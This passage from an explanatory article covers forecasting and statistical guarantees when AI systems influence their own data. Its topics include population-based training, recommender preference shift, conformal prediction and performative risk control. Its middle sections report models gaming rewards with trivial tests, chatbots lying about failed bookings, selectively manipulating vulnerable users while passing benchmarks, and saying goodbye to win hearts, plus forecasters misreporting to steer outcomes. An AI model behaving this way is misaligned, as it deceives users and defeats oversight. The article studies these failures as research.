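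The paper considers a population of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected in the previous round, which makes it the worst of the five. The paper describes a repeating cycle after this. By its reward table, though, both defectors would earn −1/2 in the following round, and copies of cooperators would start to replace them. In either case, defection doesn't take over the population.

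The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In this experiment, the agent chose at random 10% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be either one, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous move. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 1/2 each, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches to it. Repeated defection then earns −1/2 a round, which lowers that average until the agent switches back to cooperating.

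In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, with the two averages close together. In all, 10 of 30 runs ended this way, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave each agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without such a start, every agent learned to defect.

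A developer who tested the ordinarily trained agent for a million rounds could forecast almost no cooperation, with a very narrow interval. The forecast would fail if a colleague later used population-based training to tune the learning rate, even if the objective and the environment stayed the same. A forecast of behaviour has to specify the training algorithm, because the objective alone doesn't determine behaviour.

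The Q-learning runs also had different outcomes even though the algorithm was the same. Ten of the 30 runs failed, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 51% for the failure rate. That interval applies only to runs with the same artificial start.

### Context swapping and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The developer runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage in the outer loop.

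Swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning run with swapping ended in mostly cooperative play. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of a type become more or less likely to return depending on how much that type likes the top article. Seeing an article always increases their interest in similar articles. These rules produce covariate shift in who visits and concept shift in what they click on, however the network learns. The experiment tests whether population-based training adds to the shift.

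It compared 20 learners with and without the outer loop, in 20 trials with matching random seeds. The outer loop copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps and did nothing else. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The readership usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

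Some of this could be a side effect of better predictions, so the researchers also compared the shift at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more shift above it. A forecaster who extrapolated from recommenders below that threshold would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong for more accurate ones.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift on the simulated news site, and it made learning worse when there was no outer loop. In the two small tests, the best behaviour is the same in every copy of the environment. The copies of the news site start with identical readers, but each recommender changes its own readers' tastes. This self-induced shift eventually makes the copies too different for swapping to work, because a learner moved to another copy faces readers with different tastes.

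We can't estimate the size of the effect on a real site from the simulation. Its designers chose the rules by which readers change, and the results held only if the initial mix of readers was fairly even and readers came and went faster than their interests changed.

### Longer horizons

Many recommender companies have begun to optimise long-term engagement on purpose, so their systems can learn to exploit the shift they cause without a hidden outer loop. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one, using simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is easier to satisfy. Users with some preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

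The researchers used three measures to value the items users chose: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. They also trained a long-horizon recommender to do well on all three at once.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
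| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users ended up with had no value by their original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though not as far. Hiding a system's incentive to change users doesn't give it an incentive to leave their preferences unchanged.

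Carroll and colleagues then tried to forecast these shifts before deployment. They trained a model of user behaviour on histories collected under older recommenders and used it to predict the effects of new ones. Adding up the three measures, it predicted 8.9 for the ordinary long-horizon recommender and 14.9 for the one trained on all three, while the actual totals were 6.3 and 16.1. The forecast ranked the two correctly but understated the difference between them by more than a third, mostly because it overestimated the total for the ordinary recommender, which shifted users most. The researchers also knew the rule by which users choose among items, which a company wouldn't know. And they deliberately set up the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to shift users, which real settings may not encourage.

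Language models respond to the training horizon in a similar way. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which the training process scores on those tests. The tests earn a reward for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the later reward, and the model learned to write tests that all have the same correct answer, which almost any trivial program passes. Over ten runs, the measured reward was high, but the code did badly on good tests that the researchers held back.

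Farquhar and colleagues instead trained each step only on its immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. The measured reward was lower but the code was better. They proved that under this method an agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but not any later ones. The proof assumes that the overseer's judgement doesn't depend on how things turned out. In experiments where it did, the problem could return even though each step was still trained myopically. An outer loop that selected among such models by their final scores might also bring it back, as population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma.

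### Language models trained on users' reactions

Myopic training doesn't help if an undesirable reply earns a good rating immediately. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to endorse drug use to users who wanted encouragement and to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

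Most of these behaviours exploit a flaw in the ratings without changing the user. The case closest to self-induced shift involved simulated users who were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

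They also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of these users. A benchmark without the cues that identify them could miss the behaviour however long it was.

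Attempts at prevention had mixed results. Mixing safety data into training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Training over horizons of up to 10 steps didn't clearly increase manipulation compared with 1 or 2 steps, although theory suggests it should. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear increase to unstable training, so the result isn't good evidence that long horizons are harmless.

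All the users in that study were language models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test Meta ran with real people. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The company trained a model to predict these hearts and included its predictions in the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

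Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. In the new test, with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% (95% interval about 1% to 19%), and a larger weight raised it by 28% (19% to 37%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned versions by user and one user may send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

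So the forecast correctly predicted which way the average would move, even after training had used the forecast as a target. It did not predict how the chatbot would get the extra hearts. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one, and the version trained with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively, which is common when training optimizes hard for an imperfect reward model.

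This is a measured case of a deployed system gaming its users' reactions. But Han and colleagues counted hearts on individual replies and didn't measure whether users' preferences changed, so the test provides no evidence that the chatbot made people easier to please.

Evidence from another chatbot suggests that the incentive to do so exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the model's or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that often led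 to regret.

People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, so these figures don't establish that users prefer such replies. The share of flagged conversations rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from new models and how much from changes in who left ratings or what they were willing to disclose.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reinforce the pattern. They used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite this kind of problem. Selecting replies this way did not make problematic ones much more or less common, even though the raw ratings were higher for conversations with these problems. The preference model's developers had trained it for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a developer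 who trained directly on thumbs-up ratings might get a different result.

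## Can a forecast be accurate if announcing it changes the outcome?

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast cannot be accurate if announcing it changes the outcome. A forecaster who adjusts for people's reaction has to publish a different number, which causes a different reaction. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will expect that and wait there, so Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can expect that too, and so on without end.

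In separate 1954 papers, Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, showed that a forecast can be accurate even if announcing it changes the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability p for some event makes its actual probability 0.8 − 0.5p. Announcing 80% makes the probability 40%, and correcting the forecast to 40% makes it 60%. But a forecast of 53.3% remains accurate after it is announced, because 53.3% is a fixed point of the reaction (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 ≈ 0.533).

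A fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous. Let g(p) be the event's probability after p is announced. Since g(0) can't be below 0 and g(1) can't be above 1, g(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. If it has no jumps, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

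The proof doesn't show how to find the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If people in the example reacted half as strongly, so that the probability was 0.8 − 0.25p, announcing 53.3% would make the probability 66.7%, and the accurate announcement would be 64%. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, the forecaster no longer needs to know how many believe the forecast.

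There may also be several accurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw more money the likelier a run seems. This forecast is partly self-fulfilling, unlike the partly self-defeating one in the first example. Under the paper's assumptions about how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A newspaper that aimed only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though the bank would probably survive if it were published.

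### When no single forecast is right

The fixed-point argument fails if the reaction to the forecast jumps. Suppose an opponent controls the event and makes it happen exactly when the announced probability is below one half. The event then happens after a forecast of 49% but not after a forecast of 50%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, even if the forecaster knows the opponent's rule.

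In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) required only that the forecasts match the observed frequencies in the long run, and they let the forecaster choose each forecast at random. If the opponent has to act before seeing the chosen forecast, the forecaster can guarantee calibration against any sequence of events.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains such methods by one principle, which is to choose today's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors. Suppose the forecaster is choosing between 49% and 51% for rain. So far, it has rained on three more days than the 49% forecasts implied, and on one day fewer than the 51% forecasts implied. The forecaster announces 49% with probability 1/4 and 51% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen the record at 49% and improve it at 51%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Because 1/4 × 3 equals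 3/4 × 1, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. Over T days, the calibration error of the best randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, a rate that *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proved to be tight in general.

Drawing the forecast at random doesn't help Morgenstern's forecaster. People who react to a public forecast have read it, so they know which number the forecaster drew. An opponent who reads "49%" can still make the event happen.

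Defensive forecasting works even if everyone sees the forecast first. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper they first presented in 2005, imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. Before each round, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. The sceptic then wins S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a win:

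- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p, and no money changes hands.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1, since y − 1 is never positive.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0, since y is never negative.

These forecasts therefore pass any calibration test that can be written as a continuous betting strategy. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey of the method, applies it to combining expert advice and to conformal prediction.

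### Tests that the forecasts pass and fail

Defensive forecasts converge to one half against the opponent who acts on the 50% threshold. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe an even simpler defence. The forecaster announces 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, so the event happens on every even day and no odd day. If a test pools nearby forecasts, the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated, because the forecasts were all about 50% and the event happened half the time. But the forecaster was wrong by just over 50 points every day, which shows up when the test separates forecasts above one half from those below it.

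The guarantee covers only continuous tests, which give nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts. Vovk and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that an observer who measures forecasts with finite precision couldn't detect a failure on a discontinuous test. Foster and Hart argue in their 2021 paper that the limit matters little to decision makers, because someone whose choice depends on whether the chance of rain is 49.99% or 50.01% hardly cares which option they take.

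That holds only for people who respond gradually. A traveller who takes an umbrella exactly when the forecast exceeds 50% would carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Schools that help every pupil below a cutoff respond just as sharply.

Continuous tests also differ in strength. The weakest compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. Vovk and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass it by announcing 100% whenever the event has happened more often than forecast so far, and 0% whenever it has happened less often. These forecasts are useless, even though their total error never exceeds one event.

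### Perdomo's theorem

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) turned these online methods into a procedure for finding a predictor that can be deployed permanently. In each of n rounds, an online algorithm chooses a rule that turns a person's features x into a forecast. A new person then arrives, hears the resulting forecast p and produces an outcome y between 0 and 1. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new person. Farina and Perdomo later used the same kind of mixture to reach stability.

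A test in this theorem is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1. For example, a test that equals 1 for pupils at one school and 0 for everyone else checks whether the forecasts for that school are right on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test in a collection C satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) bounds the algorithm's accumulated error on any of the tests, and |C| is the number of tests. For a version of Vovk's algorithm and tests that are continuous in p, the first term is at most √(|C|/n). With 100 tests, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.010 + 0.011, or 0.021.

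Because the expectation is taken over all pupils, the bound allows an average error of up to 21 percentage points at a school with 10% of the pupils, and any error at all at a school with 2%.

The theorem doesn't require smoothness, so outcomes may jump at a cutoff. It does require the features to come from a fixed distribution, which excludes borrowers who rearrange their finances to improve their scores. Outcomes must be bounded, and reactions must follow the same distribution throughout, with each outcome depending only on that person's features and forecast. A public that gradually learns to distrust the forecaster would violate this last assumption. The algorithm learns how people react by giving real people n forecasts, some of them bad.

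### Calibrated but uninformative

Perdomo also showed that such a guarantee may have little value. In his counterexample, no features distinguish one person from another, and the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal probability, between 50% and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to within any tolerance. Even a sharp test would show an error of only one percentage point.

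The event then happens about half the time, with a variance of 0.25. The forecasts hardly vary, so they explain none of this variance, and their squared error is also 0.25. This performative risk is close to 0.2501, the maximum for any fixed forecast. Announcing 0% would reduce the risk to 0.01 by making the event's probability 1%, and announcing 100% would do the same by making it 99%.

The calibrated forecaster loses here because it doesn't use its influence. But squared error doesn't distinguish between the two ways of using that influence, even if the event is a borrower's default. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, therefore separate forecasting from steering. Their predictor estimates the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, so a school can choose the decision that suits its own goal. Training the predictor requires data from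 a trial that assigned decisions at random. Their approach replaces Morgenstern's question with an easier one, because the forecaster no longer has to find one number that stays true after people act on it.

### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

Clients often pay forecasters for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error. An honest report earns the highest expected score under such a rule. The theory behind these rules assumes that the report doesn't affect the event.

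Suppose instead that announcing p makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The accurate forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecaster who announces 100% raises the probability to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The false report scores better because it makes the event more predictable. In the earlier example, where the probability was 0.8 − 0.5p, the best-scoring report is 52.5% and the actual probability is 53.75%, so the incentive to mislead is small.

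Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast would be accurate but a different one scores better. If the reaction (how the outcome probabilities depend on the announced forecast) is a random smooth function from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly at the extremes. With squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most the reaction's steepest slope times the forecast's distance from one half, so a slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 25 percentage points.

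For two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but every rule with this kind of guarantee provably penalizes mistakes very unevenly. If the slope may be as high as 1 and the client wants an error below about 0.7 percentage points, one such rule penalizes a small mistake near two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with squared error, five outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the best-scoring report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

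One remedy is to hold the outcome distribution fixed while the forecaster chooses a report, as retraining does. A forecast that remains stable under this procedure is accurate. But a system trained this way may not stay indifferent to its influence on the outcome. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists population-based training among the processes that could still select for influential forecasts.

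Hudson studies a client who asks for a forecast under each available action and then picks the best action. Suppose that plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25%. An honest forecaster leads the client to choose A and earns an expected score of −0.69 under the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the client chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the client never tries A.

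The solution is to hire two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the other's. A more predictable plan then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the client towards it. If the client believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, an honest forecaster can get A chosen and outscore a rival who lies. Hudson proved that in equilibrium the client chooses the best action, though the basic proof assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on the difference in scores made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation a model had already learned.

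### Single cases and rare events

The online guarantees concern averages over many rounds. Foster and Hart describe hedging as "backcasting" because it repairs the past record whatever happens next, without predicting tomorrow. Adaptive prediction intervals, which widen after a miss, have the same limitation. Even when forecasts cannot affect the outcome, as with weather, a calibrated record may contain no information about the next day. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who alternates between 100% and 0% and is right every time (Foster and Hart 2023).

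A forecaster can stay within the permitted error without ever warning of a rare failure. If a system fails in one case in a thousand, a forecaster who always announces 0% has an average error of 0.001, which is below the 0.021 that Perdomo's bound allowed after a million rounds.

For a forecast about how a training run will turn out, each run is one round. With a single test and 95% confidence, the same bound falls below 1, the largest possible error, only after 63 runs. For the bound to hold, the outcome must also depend on the forecast in the same way in every run, but developers who act on a forecast often change the training procedure.

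## Which statistical guarantees survive when a system influences its own data?

Perdomo's bound takes a great many rounds to become useful. Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage (the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome) with a few dozen cases, for any predictor and any data distribution. But it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, and a system that influences its own data often, but not always, violates this condition.

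### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a developer wants intervals that contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a predictor to one part of the data and then leave it alone.
2. Apply it to n other cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call its size q.
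4. For a new case, give the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th smallest error. The new case's error, still unknown, brings the total to 100. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it is no larger than q, and the interval contains the outcome.

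This argument doesn't require independence or a good predictor. A bad predictor only makes the intervals wider. A finite interval does require enough cases, however. With eight cases, step 3 uses the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 99.9% interval requires at least 999 cases, so forecasting rare failures with this method takes a lot of data.

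The 90% is also an average over calibration sets and new cases. If one input in twenty is of an unusual kind, the intervals could miss the outcome for all of those inputs and still reach 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, wherever inputs are continuous, a method that guaranteed 90% for each individual input under all distributions would need intervals of infinite expected length.

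### Urns with feedback

A Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw changes the probabilities for the next, so the urn continually shifts its own distribution. The draws are still exchangeable, because reordering a sequence only rearranges the numerators in its probability. For example, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

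The share of red balls settles down in each run, but at the start every long-run share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 70 reds in 100 draws, the next draw is red with probability 71/102, or about 70%, while a fresh urn is still equally likely to give red or blue. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown but fixed for the whole run. A sample from one run can therefore support forecasts about the rest of that run, but not about other runs.

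Now suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its count. The order red, red, blue then has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 4/8 = 0.05. The draws are no longer exchangeable, and eventually every draw gives the same colour. If three draws gave two reds and a blue, the probability that the blue came last is 0.04/0.14, or 2/7, instead of the 1/3 that exchangeability would give. The rank argument also fails, because the newest case is no longer equally likely to hold each rank.

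*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models police patrols with an urn in which each colour stands for a district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district, and add a ball of its colour if they discover a crime. If two districts have equal crime rates, the discoveries follow the Pólya urn. They are exchangeable, but the long-run division of patrols depends on chance in the early draws. If one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols, and the discoveries are no longer exchangeable. For example, if district A has twice as much crime as B and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the probability of discoveries in the order A, A, B is about 0.076, compared with about 0.089 for A, B, A.

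The proposed remedy is to draw a second ball after each discovery and record the discovery only if the two colours differ. Most discoveries in a heavily patrolled district then go unrecorded, which offsets the extra patrols, and the recorded shares approach the true ratio of crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents weakens the runaway effect in the model but doesn't remove it.

The equal-rate case also shows that a valid interval may be of little use. A forecast of where the police will next find a crime can have exactly its stated coverage, even though the underlying records contain no information about where crime is more common.

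### Inputs that follow a known rule

Anyone who knows the rule of the squared urn can calculate the 2/7 and use it in place of 1/3. Tibshirani and colleagues do the same for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration error gets a weight based on how much more common its input is among the new cases:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Case i's share of the total weight is w(x_i) divided by the sum of w over the calibration cases and the new case. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The cutoff q is the smallest error at which the accumulated share reaches 90%.

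Of the 1,000 test tasks in the first section, 900 were easy and 100 were hard. If users later bring both kinds equally often, an easy task has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard one has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each hard task therefore counts nine times as much as an easy one. These unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², it falls from 1,000 tasks to 360.

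Tibshirani and colleagues tested whether weighting restores coverage after a shift, using 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, split at random 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift, but 82.2% when the researchers oversampled some kinds of test case. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no new outcomes.

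In ordinary covariate shift, the new mix of inputs doesn't depend on the predictor's training data, but it does when the predictor selects the inputs. For example, a protein engineer may measure the brightness of some fluorescent proteins, fit a model, and use it to propose proteins that should be brighter. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift.

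With plenty of data, splitting is enough. The engineer fits the model to one part of the data, which fixes the design rule, and calibrates on the rest, which had no influence on that rule. The weights above then apply unchanged. With a few hundred measurements, though, she may want to use all of them for both purposes. Full conformal prediction allows this by trying out candidate values y for the new protein's brightness. It keeps a value if the new protein, with that brightness, fits in with the other data. The error for each protein comes from a model trained on all the others, and the weight of protein i is proportional to

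p(x_i; the other data, including the new protein with brightness y) / p_old(x_i).

The numerator is the probability that the design rule would have proposed protein i if the new protein had replaced it in the training data.

Done naively, this requires training n + 1 models for every candidate value, or 10,767 models for 96 measurements and a grid of 111 values. In ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), the predictions are a linear function of y, so 97 models are enough. The same shortcut works for Gaussian process regression.

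Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset that contains every combination of the 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins, 8,192 in all, so they could look up the brightness of any design. In 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4%, against a target of 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. But when a model trained on 96 or 192 proteins chose designs most aggressively, many intervals spanned the dataset's whole range of brightness.

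A second experiment used a neural network and more than eight million variants of a protein from a virus shell. Coverage stayed close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17% of designs received an infinite interval. Infinite intervals help maintain coverage, and the engineer can at least tell from them that her model has gone too far from its data.

### Many rounds of selection

Protein design usually continues for several rounds, with each round's measurements used to train the next model. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proved that suitable weights give valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density. Computing the weights requires only the relative probability of each order in which the data could have arrived, as in the calculation for the squared urn.

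This guarantee is hard to use in practice because the forecaster generally has to know the joint distribution and sum its value over all (n + 1)! orderings of the data, about 40 million for ten calibration cases and one new case. Ordinary conformal prediction is popular precisely because it doesn't require knowing the distribution.

If outcomes given inputs stay fixed, both problems shrink. For multistep feedback covariate shift, the weight of case i is a ratio of two sums:

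w_i = Σ (orders with i last) Π_j p(x_j | data before j) / Σ (all orders) Π_j p(x_j | data before j).

The probabilities of the outcomes cancel because they are the same in every order. Only the selection probabilities remain, and the developer of a design algorithm knows these because the algorithm computes them. If the first n cases were a random sample, computing the exact weights after t rounds takes on the order of (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) terms. With 32 initial proteins and five rounds, this is about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by using only the last d rounds, which takes about 1,300 terms when d = 2.

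The experiments used the approximation, not the exact weights that the theorem covers. In 1,000 runs of protein design with ridge regression, 32 initial proteins and an approximation with d = 2, average coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds. With one-step weights, which ignore the earlier rounds of selection, coverage fell below the target in rounds two, three and four. With a small neural network, approximations with d = 3 or 4 maintained coverage for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinite. In active learning, which favors querying the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, an approximation with d = 3 maintained coverage for 70 steps, while simpler methods lost it.

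Prinster and colleagues could avoid infinite intervals by limiting how far the algorithm's choices moved from earlier data. They describe an underlying conflict between control, which involves change, and statistics, which requires consistency.

Whether a self-training agent meets the condition on outcomes depends on what one forecasts. An agent that chooses which protein to measure next cannot change how bright that protein is, so it meets the condition. Its model and its choices change after every measurement, but the weights account for both. The condition fails for the forecast that a developer probably cares about most, which is whether the agent will solve a given task, because training is supposed to change that outcome.

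All these methods also require that every new input could have occurred in the calibration data. If an agent invents a kind of task that could not have occurred there, reweighting the old errors cannot correct for it.

### Controlling risk while outcomes react

A bank's decisions can change both who applies for loans and how likely applicants are to default. The bank doesn't know how its data then depend on its policy, so it cannot calculate the weights. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a limit on how strongly the data react to the policy.

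Their method adjusts a single threshold λ, with higher values safer. In their example, the bank automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and refers the others to a human. At λ = 1 it approves practically nobody automatically, so it makes no costly automatic approvals. The bank starts there and lowers λ in steps. Before each step, it calculates for every candidate threshold

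average loss on the current data + sampling margin + τ × (current λ − candidate λ).

It then moves to the lowest threshold for which this total is within the chosen limit. The last term allows for people's reaction to the new threshold. Suppose the limit is 0.30 and the bank considers lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.7. If the loss on current data would be 0.12, the sampling margin is 0.03 and τ is 1.4, the total is 0.12 + 0.03 + 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.29, so the bank can go ahead. It then collects new data and repeats the calculation until the steps are too small to be worthwhile.

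Let γ be the most that the distribution of losses can move per unit of change in the threshold, measured by the earth mover's distance. If τ is at least γ and the loss varies continuously with the threshold, the expected loss stays within the limit in every round, with a probability the bank chooses in advance. With the same probability, the final threshold is not much more cautious than necessary. The guarantee on losses is stronger than one that covers only the final round, because the bank never knowingly tries an unsafe policy along the way.

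The method's weakness is that γ is usually unknown. Li and colleagues suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field and choosing a τ well above that range. But too large a τ makes the steps tiny, and if the sample is too small to guarantee enough progress, the method returns the safest threshold.

A simulation of the procedure on public credit data used a loss limit of 0.3 and 2,000 applicants per round. Applicants who could get automatic approval by lowering their risk score by 0.3 did so, which changed their features but not whether they became delinquent. The researchers knew this rule, so they could check that γ was at most 1.38. Risk stayed under control whenever τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5.

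Li and colleagues also extended the method to the average of the worst 10% of losses, which matters more than the overall average when losses are rare and large. The allowance for people's reaction must then be ten times as large, because a shift that barely changes the overall average can fall entirely on the worst tenth. Their experiment with this version used 10,000 applicants per round because about 94% of them caused no loss.

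An AI developer could use such a threshold to decide when an agent may act without asking a human. The agent's task, model and training procedure would have to stay the same as the threshold fell. If the agent also retrains between rounds, its losses change for reasons τ doesn't cover.

### Coverage where retraining settles

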